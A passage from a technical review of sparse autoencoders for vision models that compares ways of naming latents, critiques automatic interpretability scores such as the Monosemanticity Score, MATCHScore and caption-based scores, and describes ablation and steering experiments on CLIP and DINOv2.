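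On all but one measure, a latent's top-image name tended to score better the more similar it was to its steering name. One could therefore run both methods and trust the names on which they agree.

### When the two methods disagree

Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents whose two names differed most in IoU. Often the top-image method named an animal while steering accurately described a background. For one latent, the top-image method described a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, while steering described a dense tangle of branches with dark berries. The model describes the bird because the top images all contain one, which the researchers call contextual bias.

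When the top images had heatmaps, more than 40% of the names based on them described an animal instead of the background for these latents, compared with fewer than 8% when masks hid the inactive parts of each image. These figures don't represent latents in general because the researchers chose the 300 most extreme cases. They also used steering's background names as the reference, so steering has zero errors of this kind by definition.

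Masks would fail for latents like DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latent for rabbits. A mask would hide the rabbit and leave the grass, so the naming model would probably name the latent "grass". A heatmap would leave the rabbit visible, and the supposedly biased name "rabbit" would be closer to the truth. It is therefore safer to compare names from masked and unmasked images and look more closely at latents whose names differ.

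Steering can also reveal features that people might overlook in top images. By searching the names, Ferrando and colleagues found latents in Gemma's encoder for blurred backgrounds that suggest depth and for converging lines that suggest distance. Earlier research had described such features as unique to DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues call their finding anecdotal, but it illustrates how people can search a dictionary by subject once every latent has a name.

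### Showing the change as a picture

Gu and colleagues also change a latent's value, but they turn the result into a picture instead of a sentence. They start with a real image. For a patch $p$ where latent $i$ has activation value $z_{p,i}$, they multiply that value by a factor $\gamma$ and add only the resulting difference to the original vector:

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,i}\, a_i.$$

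Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes the latent's contribution, and $\gamma = 2$ doubles it. Because the rest of the original vector stays in place, the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. The edit applies only to the most active patches, enough to cover at least 80% of the latent's total activation. A separate decoder network, trained to turn patch tokens back into images, then produces an image from the edited tokens.

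Comparing the pictures for low and high values of $\gamma$ shows what the latent adds. In the earlier northern cardinal example, the red might fade while the crest stayed. The decoder can't draw from a CLS token, so for latents on that token the researchers first use gradients to find the patch-level latents that influence them most, then change the patches along those latents' atoms. The method gives a person or a language model better evidence for choosing a name, but doesn't produce one itself. Its weakness is that the decoder may also draw things that usually appear with the feature.

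The prediction test that Gu and colleagues used for text descriptions also measures how much the pictures help. The table gives the share of correct predictions for DINOv3 latents. NABirds and CUB are datasets of bird species.

| Evidence for the latent's meaning | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
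| Top images and reconstructed pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The reconstructed pictures improve the predictions by one or two points for birds and cars but make them worse for ImageNet. Images with low activation help much more and take almost no effort to collect. They rule out explanations that fit the images with the highest activation. For example, if a red bird without a crest doesn't activate the cardinal latent, that is strong evidence against the name "red". Most of the naming methods that use images show only those with the highest activation, so adding a few with low activation would probably improve their names too.

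## Do interpretability scores measure what people can understand?

Judging latents by hand is too slow for comparing whole dictionaries, and reconstruction error and L0 don't measure whether people can understand the latents. Researchers have therefore developed other automatic scores for vision SAEs. These fall into three families, and each replaces human understanding with something easier to measure.

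| What stands in for a person | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| A second vision model that compares images | The images that activate a latent resemble each other |
| Existing human annotations | The latent is active on images with a certain attribute, and responds when an edit changes that attribute |
| Captions and a language model | A one-sentence description is enough to predict where the latent is active |

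### Similarity between the images that activate a latent

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose the Monosemanticity Score. They run a large set of images through the vision model and the SAE, and rescale each latent's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Let $\tilde z_n$ be the rescaled activation on image $n$, and let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$ in the embedding space of a separate model, DINOv2. The score is a weighted average of these similarities over all pairs:

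$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde z_n\,\tilde z_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde z_n\,\tilde z_m}.$$

A pair counts heavily only if both images activate the latent strongly. Suppose a latent is active on three images out of ten, with values of 1 and 0.8 for two photos of parrots and 0.1 for a photo of a ruler. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.8 and the ruler has a similarity of 0.05 with each of them, the score is

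$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.08 \times 0.05}{0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08} = 0.66.$$

If the ruler activated the latent at 0.9 instead of 0.1, the score would drop to 0.30.

To test whether people agree with the score, the researchers recruited 71 participants on Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks. Each of 1,000 questions showed the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units, and participants chose the set that was more focused on one thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, not far above guessing, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The overall figure gives equal weight to small and large differences, so agreement would be lower for a dictionary in which most latents score about the same.

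Participants also never had to say what the images had in common. The study is good evidence that the score tracks how similar the images in a set look to people, but someone can judge that 16 textures belong together without having a word for what they share.

Pach and colleagues used the score to compare SAEs with the neurons of CLIP ViT-L/14. At the last layer, the best of CLIP's neurons scored 0.01. The best latent of a Matryoshka SAE scored 0.82 when the SAE had as many latents as the layer has neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. Results were similar at earlier layers and for three other vision models.

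The contrast is real but easy to overestimate. If a neuron's activation varies smoothly from image to image, the rescaling gives almost every image a positive weight, so the neuron's score ends up near the average similarity of two random pictures. This would happen even if the neuron tracked something as clear as brightness. A latent can score 1.00 by firing on just two nearly identical photos, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain such a latent.

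The scores of whole dictionaries are more informative than the maximum. Even without extra latents, about 90% of the SAE's latents scored higher than CLIP's neurons. Scores rose up to an expansion factor of 4 and then fell. The largest dictionaries scored lower overall than the smallest, although they contained a greater number of high-scoring latents. Sparser codes also scored higher, but an SAE with one active latent per image explained only 31.3% of the variance, compared with 74.9% for one with 50. Because discarding information can raise the score, a model trained to improve it needs a different test afterwards. This applies to proposals such as *MonoLoss* (2026), which would train models directly for monosemanticity because reconstruction and sparsity encourage it only indirectly.

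### Steering with high-scoring latents

Pach and colleagues also showed that adjusting their latents can change what a vision-language model writes. LLaVA receives its images through CLIP, so they inserted an SAE after CLIP's layer 22 and set one latent to a fixed value at every image token, without changing the language model. They gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the value of a latent for pencils, the poem mentioned more and more properties of pencils, until it was only about pencils.

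A larger test with 100 latents compared the SAE's directions with a standard method that takes the difference between two average activations. GPT-4.1-mini judged the outputs. The SAE introduced the intended concept slightly less often (48.7% compared with 53.1%), but it more often did so while LLaVA still followed its instructions (42.4% compared with 35.8%). It removed a concept and left descriptions of unrelated images intact in 52.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the other method.

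They also asked LLaVA to describe a white image in one word and measured the word's CLIP similarity to the latent's top images. Steering the latent raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Correct pairs of images and class names average 0.283 and random pairs average 0.185, so the increase from steering was about half the difference between those two averages.

A latent with a high Monosemanticity Score doesn't necessarily have a precise effect on what LLaVA writes. A latent for golden retrievers could make LLaVA talk about any kind of dog, and some latents that clearly detected a feature had no visible effect on the text.

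### Matching latents to annotations

Klotz and colleagues used images that people had already annotated. The bird photos in CUB are labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern, and the everyday scenes in COCO for 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on CLIP and DINOv2 image embeddings, and recorded only whether each latent was active on an image, not how strongly.

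They then compare a latent with an attribute much as one would grade a classifier. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's active images that have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of images with the attribute on which the latent is active. The two combine into

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where $\beta = 1$ gives both equal weight and $\beta = 0.5$ favours precision.

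Because of feature splitting, several latents together may fit an attribute well even if no single latent does. Klotz and colleagues therefore use a greedy search to match up to three latents to each attribute. They choose the latent with the best $F_{0.5}$, set aside the attribute's images that it covers, and choose the next latent for the attribute's remaining images. The search stops early if another latent would not improve the group's $F_1$.

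Suppose 100 images contain a dog. Latent A fires on 90 of them and on 90 images without dogs. Latent B fires on 45 dog images only. Latent C fires on 45 other dog images and on five images without dogs. Of the three latents, A has the highest $F_1$, at 0.64. The greedy search still starts with B, because B has the highest $F_{0.5}$, at 0.80 compared with 0.55 for A. It then adds C, which fits the remaining 55 dog images far better than A does. Together, B and C cover 90 dog images with five false positives, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.92.

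The MATCHScore is the average $F_1$ over all $A$ attributes. If $y_a$ marks the images with attribute $a$, $S_a$ is its group of latents, and $b_l$ marks the images on which latent $l$ is active, then

$$\text{MATCHScore} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F_1\Big(y_a,\ \bigvee_{l \in S_a} b_l\Big).$$

The symbol $\bigvee$ means "or", so a group counts as active if any of its latents is active. The printed formula has "and" instead, but the search algorithm uses "or". A larger dictionary produces more matches by chance, so the researchers also report the score after subtracting that of an untrained SAE.

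The score joins latents with "or", which works when the SAE has split a concept into kinds, such as terriers and spaniels, but not when it has split one into parts that must occur together. Klotz and colleagues also mention a striped belly split into one latent for stripes and one for bellies. Those latents describe the attribute only when both are active, and joining them with "or" would also include every bird with striped wings and every bird with a visible belly. A dictionary that builds attributes from reusable parts could therefore score poorly even though people would understand it well.

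Groups of three latents are also small for many attributes. When the researchers allowed up to 20 latents for each CUB attribute, about half the attributes used five or fewer, and a few used more than ten. They see such large groups as a sign that the SAE hasn't learned the attribute properly.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match an attribute for the wrong reason. If most of the birds with webbed feet in a dataset are on water, a latent for water will match "webbed feet". Distinguishing a latent for water from one for webbed feet requires a pair of images that differ only in the bird's feet.

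Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with Flux2, an image-editing model. For synCUB, Flux2 changed one attribute of a bird, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, and kept its pose and the background. For synCOCO, it removed one kind of object from a scene. The researchers didn't add objects because the result could look absurd, for example with a car in place of a table.

For each pair, let $I_{\text{add}}$ be the latents matched to the new attribute and $I_{\text{rem}}$ those matched to the old one. With $b_i$ as the on-off state of latent $i$ before the edit and $\hat b_i$ as its state afterwards,

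$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} \hat b_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} b_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} \hat b_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} b_i.$$

Each value is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if nothing changes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is the average of $\delta_{\text{add}}$ over all pairs minus the average of $\delta_{\text{rem}}$. Suppose that in 100 edits from solid to spotted, the "spotted" latents switch on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" latents switch off 40 times and on 5 times. The score is $0.55 - (-0.35) = 0.90$, out of a possible 2. For synCOCO, where edits only remove things, the maximum is 1.

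The quality of the edits limits how much the score can show. The final set includes 2,534 of 9,000 edited COCO images, and a person checked every one. For synCUB, people reviewed only the pairs flagged by an automatic classifier. In a blind check of unflagged pairs, the reviewers rejected 10.7%, so roughly one in ten may be faulty. Such errors probably lower the scores of all SAEs and matter less for comparisons between them.

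### A test with untrained autoencoders

An interpretability score should at least be higher for a trained SAE than for an untrained one. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs on CLIP with two controls, an untrained TopK SAE with random weights and purely random activations. TAPAScore showed the clearest difference, falling almost to zero for both controls on images of birds and of everyday scenes. MATCHScore also dropped clearly.

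The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over all latents, barely changed. A measure that trains a predictor to link latents with attributes failed to separate the conditions on CUB. Another, which measures whether neighbouring images in the original embedding space are still neighbours in the SAE's codes, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

Klotz and colleagues concede that the Monosemanticity Score wasn't designed to rate whole dictionaries by their average. But Pach and colleagues suggest aggregating it over a layer to judge the quality of the representation, so the test seems fair. The formula helps explain the result. With random activations, the score is roughly the average similarity between pairs of images, which is high in a dataset that contains only birds. An untrained latent has a random direction, and images whose embeddings lie near it may well look alike.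 In COCO, two street scenes with an umbrella can differ in almost everything else, which would lower the score of a well-trained umbrella latent.

The finding agrees with the earlier experiments on language models in which partly random SAEs came close to trained ones on automatic scores. It is also consistent with the user study, because people there compared individual latents, some with very different scores. The score can identify a latent with strikingly uniform images, but its average is a poor measure of whether training has achieved anything.

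### What happens in larger dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues found that matching and the response to edits can move in opposite directions as a dictionary grows. The table shows the results for SAEs on CLIP when up to three latents could match an attribute.

| Design | Matching, birds | Response to edits, birds | Matching, scenes | Response to edits, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 latents | Follows matching | Levels off or keeps rising | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
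| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows matching | Levels off or keeps rising | Peaks at 2,048, but lower than the others |
| TopK | Peaks at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | Rises to 4,096 after a dip | Roughly stable | Levels off around 2,048 | Falls only at 4,096 |

The problem is clearest for TopK on birds, where having more latents to choose from lets the search find groups that fit the annotations better but respond less reliably when the attribute itself changes. Some of the extra matches are probably coincidences in the dataset, like the match between the water latent and webbed feet. A larger dictionary may also split a concept more finely, so that an edited bird activates a closely related latent outside the matched group of three.

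The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but that advice may not apply to larger training sets. Their largest SAE has 4,096 latents, a twelfth as many as PatchSAE, but even that may be too many for CUB, which has fewer than 12,000 images, far fewer than ImageNet.

They also trained a linear probe on the original embedding for every attribute, to see how well a method with access to the labels could do. On the bird attributes, all the SAEs scored well below the probes. Much of the information the SAEs missed must therefore be present in CLIP's embedding. The SAEs either lost it or spread it over more latents than the search is allowed to combine. A probe also has an advantage unrelated to interpretability, because it can weigh every coordinate of the embedding, while an SAE's score depends on at most three on-off signals.

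The annotations also limit what these scores can measure. A latent for the blur of a moving wing can be understandable, but if no annotator recorded blur, it has no annotation to match. Annotated attributes are also ones people had already thought to look for, so these scores test known concepts better than new ones.

### Predicting activations from a description

The caption-based score of Chiaburu and colleagues needs no annotations. It adapts a test from language models, usually called the autointerpretability score, and has five steps:

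1. Train an SAE on patch tokens.
2. Divide each image into a grid of 4 × 4 squares, and have the vision-language model LLaVA describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Take ten images that strongly activate a latent. Give a language model the captions from five of them, along with the latent's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a one-sentence explanation.
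4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions from the other five images and from five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in all 160 squares.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predictions $\hat z_p$ and the actual values $z_p$.

The final score is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_p (z_p - \bar z)(\hat z_p - \bar{\hat z})}{\sqrt{\sum_p (z_p - \bar z)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p (\hat z_p - \bar{\hat z})^2}},$$

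which is 1 for predictions that rise and fall exactly in step with the latent and about 0 for useless ones. For one latent, the language model Gemma gave the explanation that it responds to green vegetation, including leaves and grass. Gemma then predicted 9 for several squares where the true value was 5, but the pattern was right and the latent scored 0.76.

Chiaburu and colleagues applied the method to 27 SAEs, one for every combination of three designs, three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT) and three datasets. They scored up to 200 of the 12,288 latents in each SAE, chosen for their high average activation. The average score per SAE ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The table gives the range for each design, with Monosemanticity Scores for comparison.

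| Design | Latents active per patch | Variance explained | Caption score | Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

All the SAEs reconstruct well, so good reconstruction doesn't ensure a good caption score. But most of them are hardly sparse, so they should be expected to reconstruct well. An L1 SAE with half its latents active uses about 6,000 of them to rebuild a vector of 384 or 768 numbers, and the TopK SAEs use about 2,400. The researchers chose a very small L1 penalty, and their encoder standardises each latent's input before the ReLU. This probably explains why half the latents are active, since about half of any set of values centred on zero is positive.

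The largest cosine between two atoms supports this suspicion, because it is 0.2111 in all six L1 SAEs trained on SigLIP and the supervised ViT, across datasets. Separately trained dictionaries are unlikely to have the same value to four decimal places unless their atoms stayed close to a shared starting point. Random directions would also give a maximum of about 0.2. The low scores of these SAEs are therefore weak evidence against sparse codes. Only the matching pursuit SAEs, with 100 active latents, provide a meaningful test, and they had the highest caption score in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

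### How far the caption score agrees with people

To validate the score, Chiaburu and colleagues asked 21 people to do the language model's job. Participants viewed five images with activations marked on them, described the concept, and predicted the activations for ten more images on a scale of 0, 1 and 2. They did this for two latents from a matching pursuit SAE, one for branches and one for bodies of water. (Studies in which people judge many more latents, using methods from psychophysics, come later.)

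The researchers then compared people's scores with Gemma's on each image. The correlation was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The interval is wide, from almost no relationship to a very close one, because it is based on only 14 images. The other six images had no activation anywhere, so no correlation could be calculated for them.

Both latents, "branches" and "water", were also easy to name, so the study can't show whether the score would be low for a latent that nobody understands. The researchers also excluded five participants whose explanations were missing or very vague for both latents. This makes sense for comparing predictions, but it removes people who had failed to understand the latents, and understanding is what the score is meant to measure.

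Gemma predicted better than the average participant for both latents, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Part of the difference may be due to participants losing patience, since the task took them about 25 minutes. Even so, a high score shows only that a language model can use the description, and a person might do worse with the same latent.

A low score is even harder to interpret because the method can fail at several points. LLaVA may leave out the relevant detail, Gemma may miss the pattern or predict badly from a good explanation, and the grid may cut an object into unrecognisable pieces. The explanations relied mostly on generic words, which suggests that the captions had lost much of the detail. The score also depends on the size of the language model. For one L1 SAE on DINOv2, the average score was 0.20 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and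 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter one. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to −0.01, so the captions do carry information about the latents.

### Why the scores don't agree with each other

Chiaburu and colleagues checked whether the caption score rises and falls with six other measures across the 27 SAEs. Besides reconstruction, sparsity and the Monosemanticity Score, they used three measures of the dictionary and its codes. The OOD score (for "out of distribution") measures how far the $n$ atoms are from real activations $x_j$, with all vectors scaled to length 1, and coherence is the largest overlap between two atoms:

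$$\text{OOD} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,\langle a_i, x_j\rangle, \qquad \text{coherence} = \max_{i \neq j}\,|\langle a_i, a_j\rangle|.$$

Connectivity is the share of latent pairs that are active together on at least one image. If $Z$ is the table of activations, with a row for each image and a column for each of the $n$ latents, connectivity is the number of non-zero entries in $Z^\top Z$ divided by $n^2$.

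Only sparsity, OOD and coherence correlated strongly with one another. Sparser SAEs had more strongly overlapping atoms, although people expect a dictionary's concepts to be clean and separate. The caption score and the Monosemanticity Score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure. The researchers conclude that no single measure of this kind can establish that an SAE is interpretable.

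The conclusion is plausible, but the lack of a link between the two interpretability scores is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Chiaburu and colleagues calculate the Monosemanticity Score by dividing by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights. In the example with the parrots and the ruler, ten images form 45 pairs, so this version gives $0.649/45 = 0.014$ instead of 0.66. Adding a thousand images that don't activate the latent would lower the score almost to zero, even though the latent would be just as focused.

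The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives this version of the formula, which divides by the number of pairs. This was probably a mistake, because the preprint reports the same scores for CLIP's SAEs as the published paper, including several of 1.00. With this formula, a latent could score 1.00 only if it fired at full strength on practically every image and the images were nearly identical.

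The effect on the results looks large. For every combination of vision model and dataset, the L1 SAEs have the highest Monosemanticity Score and the matching pursuit SAEs the lowest. The scores follow the same order as the number of active latents, which this version of the formula would produce even if all the latents were equally focused. This would also explain why DINOv2's own coordinates outscored SAE latents here, 0.060 to 0.050 at the final layer, whereas Pach and colleagues found that SAEs scored far higher. On the caption score, the SAE latents were ahead, 0.35 to 0.28.

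The 27 SAEs also come from three designs with very different sparsity, so they aren't independent observations, and a correlation across all of them mostly reflects differences between the designs. A fairer test would be to apply the published formula to individual latents within one dictionary and check whether latents whose images are similar also have predictable activations.

### How a latent can pass one test and fail another

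Even without these problems, the scores would sometimes disagree, because they measure different properties. For example, a latent that fires on anything blue would have a low Monosemanticity Score, because its images include skies, swimming pools and jays, which have dissimilar DINOv2 embeddings. But a language model could predict the latent well from the word "blue" in LLaVA's captions, which routinely mention colours. On CUB, the latent could also match one of the colour attributes.

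A latent for an unusual feather texture could have the opposite result. Its images might look so alike that participants would immediately pick them out as a set. But if CUB has no attribute for the texture, the latent can't match an annotation. If every caption mentions only brown feathers, the language model will predict activity on most brown birds.

DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latent for rabbits, which fires around the animal but not on it, would probably do well on scores that treat an image as a whole. The images that activate it all contain rabbits, it matches the annotation "rabbit", and it switches off when an edit removes the animal. But the caption score works square by square, so a language model would probably label it a grass latent and predict activity on lawns without rabbits. The latent would get a low score, although anyone can understand the description "there is a rabbit somewhere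 else in this picture".

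## Does a feature do in the model what its name says?

The name "umbrella" can describe a latent's top images perfectly even if the latent doesn't help the model recognise umbrellas. The later layers may get that information from other latents. Pach and colleagues found latents in CLIP that clearly detected a feature but had no visible effect on what LLaVA wrote. Top images, annotations and edited photographs show what makes a latent fire, but finding out what the model does with the latent requires changing its value inside the model and comparing the outputs.

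### Changing one latent and nothing else

Researchers can set a latent to zero, which is called ablation, or steer it to some other value. If they encode an activation, change one latent and pass the decoded vector back to the model, that vector also lacks whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This reconstruction error could change the model's prediction even if the edit to the latent doesn't. In PatchSAE, the error was large enough to lower CLIP's accuracy.

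Stevens and colleagues avoid this by putting the error back:

1. Encode the activation $x$ to get the code $z$, and decode it to get $\hat{x}$.
2. Calculate the error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change the value of latent $i$ from $z_i$ to $z_i'$.
4. Decode the changed code to get $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add the error, which gives $x' = \hat{x}' + e$.
6. Run the rest of the model on $x'$ and compare the output with the original one.

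The offset and all the other latents cancel out, which leaves the same kind of edit that Gu and colleagues turn into pictures:

$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,a_i.$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the input $(1.2, 1.9)$ had the code $(0, 0, 2.24)$ and an error of $(-0.144, 0.108)$. Lowering the third latent to 1.24 gives a decoded vector of $(0.744, 0.992)$. Adding the error gives $(0.6, 1.1)$, which is exactly the input minus one unit of the third atom.

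The edit changes one latent in the code, but it can weaken other features in the activation. Encoding the edited vector again would give the second latent a score of 1.1 instead of 1.9, because the second and third atoms overlap. Later layers receive the edited vector rather than the code, so some of the edit's effect may come from weakening these other features.

### Edits to birds and scenes

In the method of Stevens and colleagues, a person with a question about an image marks some of its patches, such as those showing a bird's wing. The software adds up the codes of these patches and shows the images that most activate the strongest latents. The person uses these images to guess what the model detects in the marked patches, then tests the guess by suppressing the corresponding latent.

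The researchers trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final CLS token to distinguish the 200 bird species in CUB. It was 79.9% accurate. They edited patch tokens at layer 11, so their edits could affect the CLS token only through the model's last layer. The table gives their four published examples.

| Bird in the photo | Suppressed latent | New prediction | How the new species differs |
|---|---|---|---|
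| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker | No blue plumage |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird | Gray chest |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler | No necklace |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow | Similar wing bands, no red |

Any large disturbance might change a prediction, but it would be unlikely to change it four times in a row to a similar species that lacks just the suppressed attribute. So the examples are good evidence that these latents affect classification roughly as their names suggest. But the researchers selected the examples by hand and didn't count how often such edits fail, so we can't tell from them how many named latents would pass the same test.

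The segmentation test used DINOv2 and a linear layer that assigns each patch to an object type. When the researchers suppressed a latent for sand in every patch, the model relabelled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" and "water", and the labels for the rest of the scene hardly changed. Suppressing a latent for paintings or one for toilets removed only that object from the segmentation. Without the "bed" latent, the model labelled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table".

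Stevens and colleagues conclude that the features are functionally independent because the surrounding areas stayed stable. The strength of this evidence depends on the edit. If suppression means setting the sand latent to zero, it doesn't change a patch of sky where the latent was already zero, so that patch's label could change only through the one layer of attention that follows. The researchers' interactive tool also allows negative values, which would alter every patch and test independence more strictly.

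One latent in CLIP responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest latent in DINOv2 also fired on the Brazilian images, but its top images in ImageNet were lamps. Another CLIP latent responded to a portrait of George Washington but not to one of Louis XIV. A third fired on crashes in both photographs and cartoons. DINOv2 had latents for visual details of accidents, such as crumpled metal, but none that covered crashes in every style.

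The researchers attribute the difference to CLIP's captions. This is plausible, since a caption can connect a flag with a beach that looks nothing like it. But the two models also learned from different images, and the comparison uses only one dictionary per model, so another seed might have given DINOv2 a latent for Brazil. The examples also show only what makes these latents fire. The researchers didn't suppress the "Brazil" latent to see whether CLIP stopped recognising the country.

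### The patch that causes a latent to fire

The evidence for a latent can lie outside the patch where it fires, so marking a patch and reading off its latents may miss what they depend on. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latents, for example, fire around an animal but depend on the animal itself. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found similar latents in CLIP. One of them, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background but depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image.

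Their method applies attribution to the latent instead of to the model's output. It starts with the latent's activation at one token and divides it among the inputs of the layer below, taking into account how much each token attends to the others. It repeats this layer by layer until every patch of the image has a share. The resulting map, which the researchers call the latent's effective receptive field, shows how much each patch contributed to the activation.

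The test of these maps starts with a blank image, adds patches from the original in order of importance, and measures how quickly the latent's activation returns. Suppose a latent has a value of 8 on the full image. If the five patches with the largest attribution shares bring it back to 6, while the five where the latent fires most strongly bring it back only to 2, the attribution map has better identified the patches that produce the activation.

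Patches chosen by attribution restored the activation much faster than patches chosen by activation value at every layer compared. Attribution had a small advantage even for latents that fire where their evidence is. The paper's own attribution method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention, did better than three others. One weakness of the test is that a few patches on a blank canvas look unlike anything in CLIP's training data.

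To see how often a latent's activation and the evidence for it are in different places, the researchers checked the first 100 latents in each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 by hand. Before layer 9 they found very few such latents, all of which fired on the CLS token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Many of these latents stood for abstract or composite ideas, such as "three", which no single patch can contain.

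Attribution maps can help correct a latent's name. One latent in the study seemed to detect open mouths, but its map also included the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. The maps don't show whether CLIP uses the latent for anything, because they only trace the path from the image to the latent.

### How many latents can steer CLIP?

The four bird edits show that steering can work, and Joseph and colleagues measured how often it does. For each image, they compare CLIP's output with a vocabulary $V$ of 5,000 words and turn the similarities into probabilities $P_i(v)$. They then set one latent to a fixed value at every token and calculate new probabilities $\tilde{P}_i(v)$. With the sum over words written out, the latent's steerability across the images $I$ is

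$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v \in V}\big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the original probabilities are spread thinly over many words. If steering moves all the probability to one word, the score is close to 1. If it divides the probability equally among $n$ words, the score is about $n \times (1/n)^2 = 1/n$, so the researchers' threshold of 0.10 corresponds to roughly ten words.

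Joseph and colleagues tested 12,000 of the 49,152 latents in an L1 SAE at the last layer. Of these, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold for steerability, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word. For example, a "dragon" latent led only to "dragon". In CLIP's deeper layers, typically 10–15% of latents were steerable. The share was similar for CLIP's neurons, but an SAE has many more latents than the model has neurons. In a sample of a quarter of the latents and a quarter of the neurons at the last layer, the latents could steer CLIP toward about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons toward about 50.

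The SAE's advantage comes from the size of its dictionary, which gives a larger choice of directions. The neurons reached about one word for every four of the layer's 768 units, while the latents reached one for every 22.

Steerability at the last layer is also a limited test of what CLIP does. The researchers set the latents to 150, beyond which they saw no further change. At that strength the atom probably outweighs the rest of the vector, and CLIP then only normalises and projects the result. If so, the score mostly measures whether the atom lies near a few word vectors, much like the nearest-word method of naming. It doesn't show that CLIP relies on the latent at its usual strength.

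A latent can have an effect even if its score is low. One latent moved probability towards "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" without favouring any one of them. Joseph and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary had no word for its concept. They also suggest that some latents work only in combination with others, or that extreme values push the model too far from its normal activations.

The score also doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related in meaning. A latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally gets the same score as one that equally promotes two words for trees. To fix this, Joseph and colleagues propose measuring the average distance between the promoted words and the mean word vector, weighted by probability. They justify this for words spread evenly over a sphere, but then every word is equally far from the mean, so every latent gets the same value.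 It would work better to average the promoted word vectors first and measure the length of the result, because vectors for unrelated words partly cancel, giving a shorter average than vectors for related words.

### Removing misleading cues

Steering to 150 shows what effect a direction can have, but ablation on ordinary images is a closer test of what the model uses. Joseph and colleagues tested ablation on two tasks with a misleading cue. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrities' gender, and the cue is hair colour. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is the land or water background onto which each bird is pasted.

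They chose every latent whose average activation was higher by some margin on images with the cue, then set these latents to zero. They used a validation set to choose the margin. A group is one combination of class and cue, such as waterbirds on land. Under the strict rule, the margin had to give the best overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed rule let the other groups lose up to 4% accuracy to improve the worst group's. The table shows the best layers on the test set, numbered from 0.

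| Task | Edit | Layer | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | None | – | 92.8% | 77.8% |
| | Latents, strict | 7 | 93.6% | 81.1% |
| | Latents, relaxed | 9 | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| | Neurons, relaxed | 1 | 93.5% | 80.6% |
| Waterbirds | None | – | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| | Latents, strict | 2 | 69.0% | 24.6% |
| | Latents, relaxed | 5 | 70.1% | 36.6% |
| | Neurons, either rule | Any | 68.8% | 22.4% |

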